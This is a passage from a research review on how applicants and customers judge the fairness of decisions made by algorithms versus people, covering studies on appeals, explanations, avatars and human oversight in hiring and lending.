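Gizem Yalcin, Stefano Puntoni and two colleagues interviewed and surveyed managers from several industries. According to their summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, most of the managers thought that customers would resent a rejection more from an algorithm than from a person, but would take an acceptance equally well from either.

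In most of the experiments in *Thumbs Up or Down*, participants applied for something such as a loan or a membership and learned that either an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected them. Accepted applicants rated the company higher, and were more willing to recommend it, when an employee had made the decision. Rejected applicants rated the company about the same either way. Rotterdam School of Management (2022), where two of the researchers worked, describes the result for rejections more cautiously, as a smaller gap. The article contains ten studies, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*.

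Yalcin's team attribute the pattern to self-esteem, which most people protect by taking credit for good results and blaming others for bad ones. Applicants can easily take credit for being accepted by a person, because a person can recognise what is special about them, but they think an algorithm treats them as numbers. They can easily blame a rejection on either, since a person can be prejudiced and an algorithm can overlook what makes someone unusual. Puntoni told Wharton's interviewer that customers could instead have reasoned that if algorithms are more objective than people, an algorithm's approval should be better evidence of merit.

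Another of the experiments tested a way to make an algorithm's approval more flattering. Participants applied to a country club, which accepted all of them. They liked the club about equally whether they were accepted by a person called Sam or by an algorithm with the name Sam and a cartoon face, but they liked it less when the algorithm had no name or face. The name and face were not evidence of how carefully the algorithm had read their application. Perhaps the feeling of being recognised depends on surface cues, or perhaps some participants forgot that the cartoon Sam was an algorithm.

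Telling customers that an employee was monitoring the algorithm did little to improve their reaction to an acceptance. When the company did not reveal who had decided, customers reacted as if a person had. A company that wants grateful customers therefore has a reason not to disclose its use of software, which the researchers acknowledge is an ethical problem.

### Credit, blame and self-esteem

Research on human decision-makers had already linked the fairness of a procedure to whom people credit or blame for the result. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, argue that people forgive a bad result more easily when the procedure was fair, but find it harder to blame the result on the procedure. Someone who fails a fair test, for example, has to consider that she was not good enough, because she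 can't blame the examiner for rigging it.

In one study, 276 American police officers recalled a recent encounter with a colleague. When the colleague had behaved fairly, officers who were happier with the result had higher self-esteem. When the colleague had been unfair, their happiness with the result made no reliable difference. This is weak evidence by itself, because the result, the colleague's fairness and the combination of the two explained only 3% of the variation in self-esteem.

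In a second study, 111 students took a test of managerial potential and were told, at random, that they had done well or badly. The same pattern appeared. Students who thought the scoring was fair also attributed their result more to their own ability and effort (a correlation of 0.52), and this seemed to account for the pattern. However, cause and effect are less certain because the researchers had to rely on the students' own opinions of the scoring. They had described it to some students as fair and to others as unfair, but the descriptions did not change what the students thought of it.

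If the warehouse applicant thinks a program rejected her because it could not understand the gap in her CV, she has no reason to doubt that she would be a good shift manager. She would also have little reason to feel proud if the same program had accepted her. This reasoning fits Yalcin's result for acceptances, and it implies that people who trust software to judge them accurately should take more pride in its approval and feel more hurt by its rejection. An experiment could test this by giving some applicants convincing evidence that the software had considered everything they wrote.

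### Do the findings conflict?

Yalcin's result contradicts the prediction about software but not necessarily Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding. The studies in their review mostly varied how well someone carried out a decision, for example whether employees got an explanation or advance notice, whereas Yalcin's team varied who decided. Software can seem both more consistent and less attentive than a person, so it is not simply a worse version of a human procedure. An accepted applicant may miss the attention, while a rejected one may also consider that a human could have been prejudiced. If so, s is larger after good news, and the first assumption behind the prediction is false.

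Yalcin's team also asked about the company, while much of the other research asks about fairness, but this difference explains less than it might seem to. Many of the samples in the 1996 review measured trust in an organisation or commitment to it, which is close to what Yalcin measured. The pattern also appears in at least one measure of fair treatment, as the North Americans who imagined hearing from a manager or an AI found the manager clearly more respectful only when the news was good. In Newman, Fast and Harmon's first study, by contrast, the fairness gap was about the same for promotions and layoffs. None of these three projects found that software does the most damage when the news is bad.

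But a company can still lose more goodwill when software rejects an applicant than when a person does. Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager, having an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions, and then receiving a rejection letter. Either an AI or a human recruiter handled both the interview and the rejection. Half the letters gave a reason, which was that the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience.

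| Average rating (1–5) | AI, no reason | Human, no reason | AI, reason given | Human, reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the result | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fairness of the process | 1.70 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 2.32 |
| Treatment | 1.69 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the company | 1.49 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 1.94 |

When no reason was given, participants rated the AI lower than the recruiter on all four measures, including willingness to recommend the company, which Yalcin's team also measured. Giving a reason shrank the gap in willingness to recommend from 0.26 points to 0.08. Reasons helped the AI more than the recruiter on every measure, although the differences for process fairness and recommendations could be due to chance. This fits Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding, since a better procedure made a bad result easier to accept.

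The story described a bad interview conducted by the AI, which gave participants something to be angry about. This may explain why Malin and colleagues found a gap where Yalcin's team found little or none. However, everyone in the experiment was rejected, so the results do not show whether the gap would have been larger or smaller after a favourable decision.

Even a small gap after rejections can matter more to an employer than a large one after acceptances, because employers reject most applicants. Suppose that using software costs a company 0.5 points of goodwill with each person it accepts and 0.1 points with each person it rejects. A lender that approves 70% of applicants loses an average of

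0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38 points

per applicant. An employer that hires 2% loses

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.11 points

and about nine-tenths of that loss comes from the people it rejected. These figures are invented, but they show how managers could be wrong about the typical customer and still be right to worry about rejections in hiring.

### Passing matters more than the algorithm's design

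These comparisons concern the gap between software and people, which is much smaller than the effect of the answer itself. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk that an algorithm would review their work history and decide whether they earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to jobs that often pay better. There was no algorithm, and workers passed or failed at random.

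Workers who failed rated the algorithm 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale than those who passed. With a standard deviation of 1.5, that is an effect size (d) of about 0.7, compared with an average of 0.26 for the gap between software and human decision-makers in Moritz's meta-analysis. Some workers also saw error rates that differed sharply between groups, such as 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men, while others saw nearly equal rates. Unequal error rates lowered the ratings by only 0.41 points.

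Some workers who failed may have rated the algorithm lower because they thought it was inaccurate, rather than because the result went against them. Of the workers, 426 had expected to pass, and a good worker who failed had evidence that the algorithm was inaccurate, as it was. Self-interest better explains why workers who had expected to fail also rated the algorithm lower when they did.

The researchers varied four other features: who built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the organisation published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions case by case. Together these explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. If procedure matters most to people who get bad news, these features should have mattered more to those who failed, but there was no reliable sign of this. Wang, Harper and Zhu acknowledge that a sentence about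 who built an algorithm may be too weak a test, because most people cannot tell what difference the builder makes.

The result for staff review points, if anything, towards Yalcin's pattern. When error rates were equal across groups, staff review raised ratings by about 0.2 points among workers who passed and lowered them by about the same amount among those who failed. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed statistical significance. No version of the experiment left the decision entirely to a person, so it did not test whether workers would have reacted better to failing if a human had decided.

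### Rejection by an avatar

Giving software a face, as the country club did, might also affect how people react to bad news. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany, Britain and the United States took a short spoken interview for a customer support job with a photorealistic avatar that could respond to their answers. The avatar was a Black or white man or woman, as was each of the 215 participants in the analysis. The same avatar then rejected every participant in a recorded video.

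Before the rejection, participants rated their trust in the avatar at about 5.5 out of 7. Afterwards, they rated the fairness of the result below the midpoint of a five-point scale. The experiment cannot show how far the rejection lowered anyone's opinion, because the researchers measured trust only before it and fairness only after it, and no participant got the job. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, nevertheless presents the results as a change of view.

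Lau and colleagues found some evidence that an avatar's resemblance to participants affects how fair they think the result is. Participants rated the fairness of the result at 2.90 when the avatar shared neither their race nor their sex and 2.92 when it shared both, but at 2.64 when it shared only their sex and 2.62 when it shared only their race. Lau and colleagues suggest that a partial match makes people scrutinise the avatar more closely. The difference is modest (d of about 0.3), and the team tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, so the study needs repeating.

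Participants also suspected ethnic bias more when the avatar was of another race (2.19 out of 5, against 1.82), though most people in both groups probably doubted that there was any. A human identity made an acceptance more welcome in Yalcin's experiment, but here the avatar's appearance gave some rejected applicants a reason to suspect prejudice. An employer has to choose the avatar before it knows whom it will hire, and most applicants who meet the avatar will not get the job.

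## Do people want a say for its own sake or to correct mistakes?

If the warehouse applicant asks for an appeal, she may hope that someone will read about her father and give her the job, the motive emphasised by the instrumental account of fairness. She may also want the company to hear her out even if its answer stays the same, which the relational account emphasises. Researchers can separate these motives by giving people a say that cannot change the decision.

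### A say that comes too late

Folger's 1977 work on how rewards are shared out gave early evidence that people value a hearing in itself. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, people with a voice felt less unjustly treated even when speaking up did not improve what they got. But they may have expected it to help when they spoke, and that expectation would be enough to explain the result on the instrumental account.

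In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley let some participants speak without any expectation of influencing the decision. Students worked towards a target that an experimenter set. One group only learned the target, while another gave their opinions before the experimenter settled it. A third group could give their opinions only after learning the target and hearing that it was final.

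The students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late, then those who never spoke. The instrumental account does not easily explain why a late say was better than none, since an opinion cannot change a target that is already settled. It easily explains why an early say was better than a late one, although people may also find it more respectful to be asked in time. The students' sense of control accounted for only part of the benefit of voice.

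Evidence from a workplace is less favourable to the relational account. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* reports a survey of 157 production workers about how their organisation set budgets. Workers who had a voice thought the procedure fairer because it gave them some control, and the researchers could not confirm that expressing a view had any value of its own. A budget affects people's work for months, so these workers had more reason than the students to care about the result. The survey was small, though, and may have missed a modest effect.

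Two sets of experiments suggest that the value of a hearing also depends on the person and the listener. In *Self Appraisal ‘Voice’ and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), people assessed their own written work after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. Those who appreciated the chance to speak more also saw the evaluation as fairer, though this is only a correlation, because researchers can't randomise appreciation. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's wish to voice a grievance depended on the characteristics of the authority hearing it. A text box that feeds into a program may therefore be worth less to people than a conversation, even when both lead to the same decision.

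Bobocel and Gosse point out that the vast majority of experiments on procedural justice have varied voice and not the other rules on Leventhal's list. Companies that use software to make decisions are more likely to offer something other than voice, such as an appeal, an explanation or an audit.

### Choosing between two hiring systems

Wang and colleagues tested how much applicants value these other features. They recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work, three-quarters of whom said that an AI had evaluated them before. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in six ways:

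- Decision-maker: the AI alone, a person after the AI's suggestions, or a person after the AI's screening.
- Error rate: the system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- Explanation: applicants get a meaningful explanation of the decision, or none.
- Opt-out: applicants can or cannot ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- Appeal: a person will or will not look again at a rejected application.
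- Bias audit: the system has or has not had an independent check for bias.

In this conjoint experiment, a computer set each feature of a system at random and independently of the others. Each of 1,919 people made eight choices between two systems, for a total of 30,704 systems, about half of which offered an appeal. Because the computer assigned appeals at random, the systems with and without one had the same mix of error rates, decision-makers and other features, apart from small chance differences. People chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so the appeal itself must have raised the chance of being chosen by about 15.6 percentage points.

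The method also sometimes made people choose between a right of appeal and a lower error rate. Almost anyone would say yes if a researcher simply asked whether they wanted a right of appeal.

| Feature | Chosen without it | Chosen with it | Effect on the chance of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides after the AI's suggestions | 32.0% | 60.4% | 0.287 |
| A person decides among those the AI passes | 32.0% | 57.5% | 0.257 |
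| Appeal | 42.3% | 57.9% | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 43.5% | 56.5% | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 43.7% | 56.4% | 0.128 |
| Bias audit | 46.6% | 53.5% | 0.068 |
| Wrongful rejections of 10%, not 30% | 35.7% | 64.2% | 0.285 |

The effects come from a statistical model that allows for chance imbalances, so some differ slightly from the gap between the two percentages.

Together, the two kinds of human involvement raised the chance that people would choose a system by 27.2 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants would therefore be about as popular as a system that has both kinds of human involvement and wrongly rejects 30%. These averages don't show how many people would accept more wrongful rejections in exchange for human involvement.

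The bias audit had the weakest effect. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, because an audit looks for unfairness between groups and gives an individual nothing to use. An explanation cannot reverse a decision either, yet its effect was nearly twice as large. Perhaps people value an explanation more because the company addresses it to them.

### Is an appeal worth more when the system makes more mistakes?

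Wang's team could now test why people value an appeal. The appeal's value may have a part that depends on how often the system makes mistakes and a part that does not:

V(e) = s + be

The value of an appeal can be written as s + b×e, where e is the error rate, b×e is the value of having mistakes corrected, and s is everything else, including any value in the hearing itself. If people want an appeal only to correct mistakes, s is zero and the appeal should be three times as valuable at an error rate of 30% as at 10%. The appeal's average effect was 0.156, so its effect should then have been roughly 0.08 at 10%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.23 at 30%.

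In fact, the effect hardly moved. It was 0.150 at the lowest error rate and rose by an estimated 0.001 between 10% and 30%.

A small, statistically unclear change does not prove that there was no real change, since a weak experiment would also produce this result. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, fell between −0.05 and 0.05.

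| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | 0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | 0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | 0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |

The appeal, opt-out, explanation and audit all passed at a bound of 0.05. That bound is a matter of judgement, and it is generous for the audit, whose entire effect was only 0.068. But the appeal and opt-out also passed at a stricter bound of 0.03.

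Even if the appeal's effect rose by 0.022, the top of the interval, the part that depends on errors would make up only about a seventh of the appeal's value at an error rate of 20%. Error correction would therefore explain little of that value. This calculation is rough, because the chance of choosing a system is not quite the same as its value to the chooser.

The effect of human involvement was smallest at the highest error rate, whereas the error-correction account predicts that it would grow as errors rise. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The drop was no longer reliable when the researchers used a different standard model, and they do not conclude that people care less about human involvement as errors rise.

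Another comparison also counts against the error-correction explanation. A person can see the applications the AI would reject when it only makes suggestions, but not when it screens first. Applicants who wanted a person to catch mistakes should therefore have preferred the suggestion arrangement more strongly at higher error rates. They preferred it slightly, by 0.030, but the preference did not grow with the error rate.

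### Other reasons for a flat line

Wang and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake. They acknowledge that applicants may doubt that an appeal works. An applicant might reason that a company willing to reject 30% of qualified applicants by mistake won't take much care over appeals. The appeal would then have more mistakes to correct but less chance of correcting each one, so the two effects could cancel out. Applicants might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests.

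For either explanation to work, the cancelling would have to be almost exact, which seems unlikely. A simpler possibility is that people judged each feature separately. Someone choosing between two six-row descriptions may go down the rows, count an appeal as one good thing and a low error rate as another, and pick the system with more good things. This person might want an appeal only to correct mistakes and still value it equally at every error rate, because they never considered how the error rate affects an appeal's usefulness. The other combinations the researchers tested also had little effect, which fits this explanation. For example, an appeal was worth only 0.025 more when a person was already involved in the decision, and this difference also disappeared under the different model.

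The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to vary how well the appeal works. If one system's appeals reversed 80% of wrongful rejections and another's reversed 5%, people who cared only about correcting mistakes should strongly prefer the first. Participants in the experiment were told only that an appeal was available.

The choices were also hypothetical. Participants had not just lost a job, did not have to write a letter or wait six weeks for an appeal, and could not refuse both systems. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's finding that procedure matters most after a bad result suggests that a real rejection could change people's motive for wanting a say as well as its strength. A rejected applicant is thinking about one particular mistake rather than an error rate among qualified applicants in general.

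The experiment gives good evidence that a more accurate system does not make applicants less interested in an appeal. It gives weaker evidence that they want the appeal as a sign of respect, because Wang's team did not measure respect or standing. The team also notes that distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern.

### What an appeal adds to a refused loan

Borrowers face similar questions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a bank's refusal of a loan to someone called Kim. Their 267 participants read one of 24 versions of the story, which varied the following:

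- Explanation: some read how much each fact about Kim had counted and what would have got the loan approved, while others read only which facts the bank had asked for.
- Human oversight: the system decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases where it was unsure.
- Appeal: Kim could not appeal, or could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh on the same information.
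- Stakes: Kim wanted to buy a house or go on holiday.

Participants who read an explanation rated informational justice much higher (d ≈ 1.1), and those who read that Kim could appeal rated procedural justice higher. Neither human oversight nor the stakes affected either rating. For procedural justice, the data were about seven times as probable if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

Yurrita's team also checked whether explanations and appeals work better together, as they should if people want reasons mainly to contest them. They found no sign of this. The data were about 13 times as probable if explanations did not change the effect of appeals on procedural justice as if they did. Yet people can imagine using an explanation to contest the reasons it gives. In a preliminary study, 28 of 58 participants said they would contest which facts the bank had used or how much weight it gave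 them.

The detailed ratings fit less well with the idea that an appeal gives people a voice. Participants rated on a scale from −3 to 3 whether Kim could express views during the process. The average was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could send new information and −0.65 when a different person would decide afresh. An appeal raised the rating, but on average participants still disagreed that Kim had a voice. The appeal had by far its largest effect on ratings of whether Kim could get the decision corrected. This seems to support the instrumental account, though the question about correction is close to a check of whether the story mentioned an appeal.

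Sending new information did not seem to give Kim more of a voice than asking for a fresh decision, even though asking for a fresh decision did not let Kim say anything new. One reason might be that the information went back to the same system. Some participants wrote that they wanted Kim to be able to discuss the decision with someone at the bank.

These participants were also judging an offer that Kim had not yet taken up, whereas Lind, Kanfer and Earley's students had said what they thought while an experimenter listened. People may value the right to speak less than speaking itself, so studies that only mention an appeal could underestimate the value of a good one. They could also overestimate the value of a bad one, since nobody in the story had to deal with a slow or careless review.

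Lyons and colleagues compared different kinds of review in *What's the Appeal?* (2022). According to Yurrita's team, participants thought the kind that let them add new information was the fairest, because it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who carried it out.

Yurrita and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because Lyons's participants could compare the reviews, while each of their own participants saw only one. Binns and colleagues likewise found clear differences between explanation styles only when people saw them side by side. A rejected borrower typically sees only the appeal that the bank offers, so the bank might gain little goodwill by choosing the better kind. Lyons's team also used a different method from Yurrita's, relying on participants' written reasons for their preference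 rather than on rating scales.

The preference for adding new information is consistent with both accounts of fairness. Adding information lets borrowers tell their side of the story, and it also gives the bank a fact that could win them the loan. A fresh decision on the same information can correct a mistake without giving borrowers a say.

Yurrita and colleagues mention an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs made an algorithmic decision seem fairer.

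### Changing the result directly

People who appeal ask someone else to change the decision, but they could also change it themselves. Lee, whose vignettes compared managers and algorithms, later ran a laboratory study with colleagues, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants first saw an explanation of the fairness standards the algorithm followed, then one of how it had arrived at their shares. Finally, the group could adjust the division together.

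Explaining the standards did not make the division seem fairer. Explaining the shares made the division seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Being able to adjust the shares, which Lee's team call outcome control, consistently made it seem fairer.

Part of the reason was instrumental, since people moved goods to those who wanted them more. But participants also learned that no division could satisfy everyone, which made them more accepting of the algorithm's limits. The discussion also brought people into a decision that software had made alone. An individual job applicant could not have this kind of control, because she can't be allowed to give herself the job and the other applicants aren't there to negotiate with.

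People seem to value even a little control. Wang and colleagues cite *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. If they had wanted control only to improve accuracy, such a small adjustment should have mattered very little to them. However, these participants were deciding whether to use a tool, not waiting for its decision about them, and they may have overestimated how much their adjustments helped.

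### Explanations that correct nothing

A reason for a rejection can also matter to people who cannot contest it. In the experiment by Malin and colleagues, rejected applicants had no appeal, but they generally still reacted better to a letter that mentioned the leading candidates' greater experience. Malin's team adapted the scenario from a 2001 study of human recruiters by Gilliland and colleagues, who had expected that such a reason would not make the process seem fairer, because it is about the winner's qualifications and not about how the company chose. The reason did make the process seem fairer in the 2001 study, and Malin's Austrian participants reacted in the same way.

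An AI that gave a reason was rated about the same as a recruiter who gave none. But all the average ratings were well below the midpoint of the scale, so the reason only made a bad experience less bad.

Malin and colleagues predicted that giving a reason would help a recruiter more than an AI, because they expected distrust of algorithms to weaken the effect of the AI's reasons. Instead, reasons helped the AI more. This difference was not reliable for the fairness of the process or for willingness to recommend the company, and Malin's team still count their prediction as confirmed on those two measures. But an unreliable difference in the opposite direction does not support the prediction.

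Giving a reason may help more when an AI makes the decision than when a person does, because people have less idea how an AI decides. They can imagine why a recruiter might prefer someone with fifteen years of experience, but they may suspect that an AI's unexplained rejection could be based on almost anything. This fits Yurrita's finding that explanations made the most difference to people who knew little about AI. Those people had especially low opinions of the bank's information when the bank gave no explanation.

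However, Yurrita and colleagues cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues, who found that fuller explanations improved people's opinion of the information but also led them to question how the system used particular facts about the applicant. Yurrita's team did not see that drawback in their own study, perhaps because they had left out gender and marital status, which would have given participants an obvious reason to object.

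The evidence is mixed on whether explanations matter less to people when software is more accurate. In Wang's experiment, participants valued an explanation about the same at every error rate. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues in which people wanted to understand an AI's decisions however accurate it was, but thought this mattered less when the AI was more accurate. Nussberger's participants rated AI systems for many uses as outside observers, whereas Wang's chose a system to judge their own applications. So people may see an explanation partly as a substitute for accuracy when they think about AI in general, but mostly as something a company owes them when they apply for a job.

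The content of a reason determines whether a person can also use it to correct a mistake. If the company told the warehouse applicant that the gap in her CV had counted against her, she could reply that she had been nursing her father. The letter in Malin's experiment referred to other candidates' experience, which the warehouse applicant could not check or dispute.

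## Does a human decision-maker make an automated process seem fair?

A company that wants to keep its software but reassure applicants can bring in a person. Whether that helps depends on the job it gives the person. The warehouse company could handle its applications in four ways:

- Software alone: the program rejects a CV and nobody looks at it.
- Software with human adjustment: the program scores every CV, and a recruiter may move the scores up or down within limits.
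- A human advised by software: a recruiter reads the CVs and decides, but may consult the program's scores.
- A human alone: the recruiter has no program.

Applicants do not think the two mixed arrangements are equally fair, although an employer could describe both as having "a human in the loop", a common phrase for any automated process in which a person plays some part.

### Adjusting the software's answer

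Newman and colleagues expected people to judge a mixed procedure by whether a human or an algorithm does most of the deciding. In their Study 3, 189 American workers on Mechanical Turk read that a company had used one of four arrangements to set its end-of-year bonuses. In one, the personnel team could change the algorithm's figures by up to 10%. In another, the team worked out the bonuses itself and could consider an algorithm's recommendations.

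Participants thought the procedures led by the personnel team were fairer than those led by the algorithm (d = 0.47), apparently because they believed the team gave more weight to qualities such as leadership. Newman's team concluded that human involvement restores a sense of fairness only when a human is the default decision-maker, not when a human can only adjust an algorithm's answer.

The evidence on adjustment is thin. Only about 47 people read about each arrangement, so the margin of error for comparing any two is roughly 4/√94, or 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers compared groups of arrangements and did not report a direct test of the adjusted algorithm against the unadjusted one. They could have missed a small benefit from the power to adjust.

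Letting a human adjust an algorithm's output probably helps the people it judges less than it helped the forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments, who made the adjustments themselves. An employee whose bonus depends on an algorithm gains no control when someone in personnel can change the figure, and she may never learn whether anyone considered changing hers.

### A manager with an algorithm's help

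Lavanchy and colleagues found that, in hiring, having a manager help the software restored only part of the perceived fairness lost through automation. They asked 249 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine applying for a job that matched their profile, told them who would screen the CVs, and had them rate the fairness of the process from 0 to 10.

| Who screens the CVs | Fairness (0–10) |
|---|---|
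| The hiring manager | 7.95 |
| The hiring manager, assisted by an algorithm | 4.97 |
| An algorithm, without the manager | 3.79 |

The algorithm alone and the manager alone were 4.16 points apart, and adding the manager to the algorithm closed 1.18 points of that gap. Adding an algorithm to a manager's work therefore accounted for most of the gap, which is a much worse result for mixed procedures than Newman's.

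The wording may explain some of the result. Lavanchy's team call the mixed arrangement a manager "assisted by a computer algorithm", but in their discussion they describe a manager who chooses from a list the algorithm has drawn up. Participants who pictured such a list would have expected the algorithm to reject most applicants before the manager saw them. The description of the algorithm working alone also stressed that the manager would not intervene, which probably made his absence more noticeable than it would be in a real advertisement.

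In a further study, 272 people learned whether they had been shortlisted before they learned who had screened them. Those on the shortlist rated the fairness of the process 7.30 if a manager had screened them and 5.11 if an algorithm had. People shortlisted by an algorithm thought the process was about as fair as people rejected by a manager did.

A company could instead try to improve the software's reputation. In another of Lavanchy's studies, some participants read that the decision-maker, whether algorithm or manager, could understand the nuances of a CV and used information about existing employees' performance. This narrowed the gap by about 1.1 points, nearly as much as the manager's help had, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also partly due to a lower rating for the manager, perhaps because participants had expected a manager to do something more personal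 than match CVs to past employees.

### Police, schools and refugees

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk about three ways public authorities use software to make predictions about people: predicting where violent crime will happen, choosing which pupils a school should admit, and matching refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about all three, with the same degree of human involvement in each.

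In the high-involvement version, the official received the computer's assessment and always analysed the case himself. In the low-involvement version, he usually relied on the computer and only sometimes did his own analysis, but he could overrule the computer. When the computer decided alone, nobody could overrule it.

| Fairness (1–7) | Human alone | High involvement | Low involvement | Computer alone |
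|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee matching | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Unlike Newman's and Lavanchy's participants, these people thought a person and a computer together were fairer than a person alone. One likely reason is that the high-involvement procedure included two full analyses of every case, whereas a lone official made only one. Participants also thought it was the most accurate, which statistically accounted for much of its advantage in perceived fairness over the official alone.

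Participants considered the computer alone less fair than the official, although they thought the two were about equally accurate (4.83 and 4.90), so accuracy did not explain the computer's low rating. Software seems to make a procedure look more accurate, while a person adds something else that people want. The experiment cannot show what that is, because it did not include questions about respect.

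The usual preference for a human disappeared in policing, where participants rated an officer and a computer as almost equally fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had damaged public trust in officers. In school admissions, where people trusted the human decision-makers more, participants rated a process with little human involvement as less fair than one run by people.

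All these differences are small. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.55, the figure the researchers use in their calculations, d is about 0.36 when high involvement is compared with the computer alone, and 0.13 when low involvement is. Every average was above the midpoint, so on average the participants did not consider even the computer's decisions unfair.

Other studies of public decisions have also had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kern and colleagues in which people thought decisions led or assisted by humans were fairer than fully automated ones. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach mention a study by Simmons in which 600 people saw no difference in fairness between a judge who decided on bail with a computer program's help and one who decided without it.

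### Who should go first?

Employers often split a decision into rounds. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Who should be first?*, asked 134 American employees about a company with two rounds of interviews. Either an AI chose who passed the first round and managers chose whom to hire, or the reverse. On a five-point scale, participants rated procedural justice at 3.28 when managers made the final choice and 2.80 when the AI did (d = 0.50).

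A similar study of promotions, with 183 Chinese employees, gave 3.55 and 3.06. This time the researchers also varied the description of the AI. When it was described as able to assess candidates on only a few aspects, participants thought it much less suited to making the final choice than the first cut. When it was described as able to recognise people's abilities and rarely miss anything relevant, they thought its power matched its ability about equally well in either order.

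Jiang's team argue that this match between power and ability explains the fairness ratings. But in the American study, ratings of the match and of fairness correlated at 0.85, so participants may have been expressing one overall opinion in both sets of answers. The researchers also did not test a process in which managers handled both rounds or the AI handled both, so the results do not show how much less fair a process seems when a company uses an AI in either round.

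People prefer the AI to go first and managers second, but in that order the AI rejects more applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 pass the first round and 10 get jobs. If the AI goes first, it rejects 900 people, who never meet a manager, and the managers reject 90. If the managers go first, those numbers are reversed. Participants who imagine the whole process may think mostly about the person who makes the offer, but most applicants are rejected in the first round.

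### Deciding and supervising

Having a person make the decision can matter a great deal to applicants, as in Wang's choice experiment. But human supervision of an automated decision may add almost nothing, as in Yurrita's loan scenario, where a bank employee checked only the doubtful cases.

Wang and colleagues think the results differ for two reasons. Their participants chose between systems side by side, which makes people notice differences they might overlook when reading about one system. Their descriptions also stated who made the decision, whereas the employee in Yurrita's study only supervised. Readers could not tell whether that employee had looked at Kim's application.

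Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results suggest that both reasons are partly right. Each of their participants saw only one arrangement and still gave higher ratings when the official analysed every case, so the effect does not require a side-by-side choice. But the effects were modest, and occasional checks increased ratings by only about d = 0.13. Yurrita's sample was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect, so the bank employee might have made the process seem very slightly fairer.

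Wang's job seekers cared more about having a person choose among the applicants the AI had passed than about having a person review a rejection. This does not fit well with the idea that applicants want a person to consider their own case, because an applicant rejected by the AI gains nothing when a person chooses among the others, but may get a job if a person reviews her application.

Perhaps job seekers imagined that they would pass, or saw the words "human decides" and did not work out whose applications the human would see. Either way, an arrangement can reassure applicants without protecting those who most need protection.

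### Does the reviewer catch mistakes?

Even a reviewer who sees every application may change little. Wang and colleagues cite Green's 2022 article on policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and a 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as evidence that reviewers can defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. They also cite Sele and Chugunova (2024), who found that people who intervened made automated decisions less accurate. That study's title, *Putting a human in the loop: Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy*, indicates that human involvement also made people more willing to use the system.

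Reviewers can go wrong in both ways because correcting software is harder than it sounds. Suppose the software makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share a of them right. The reviewer reverses a share q of its decisions, and a share h of those reversals correct a mistake. The rest spoil a correct decision. The accuracy after the review is then

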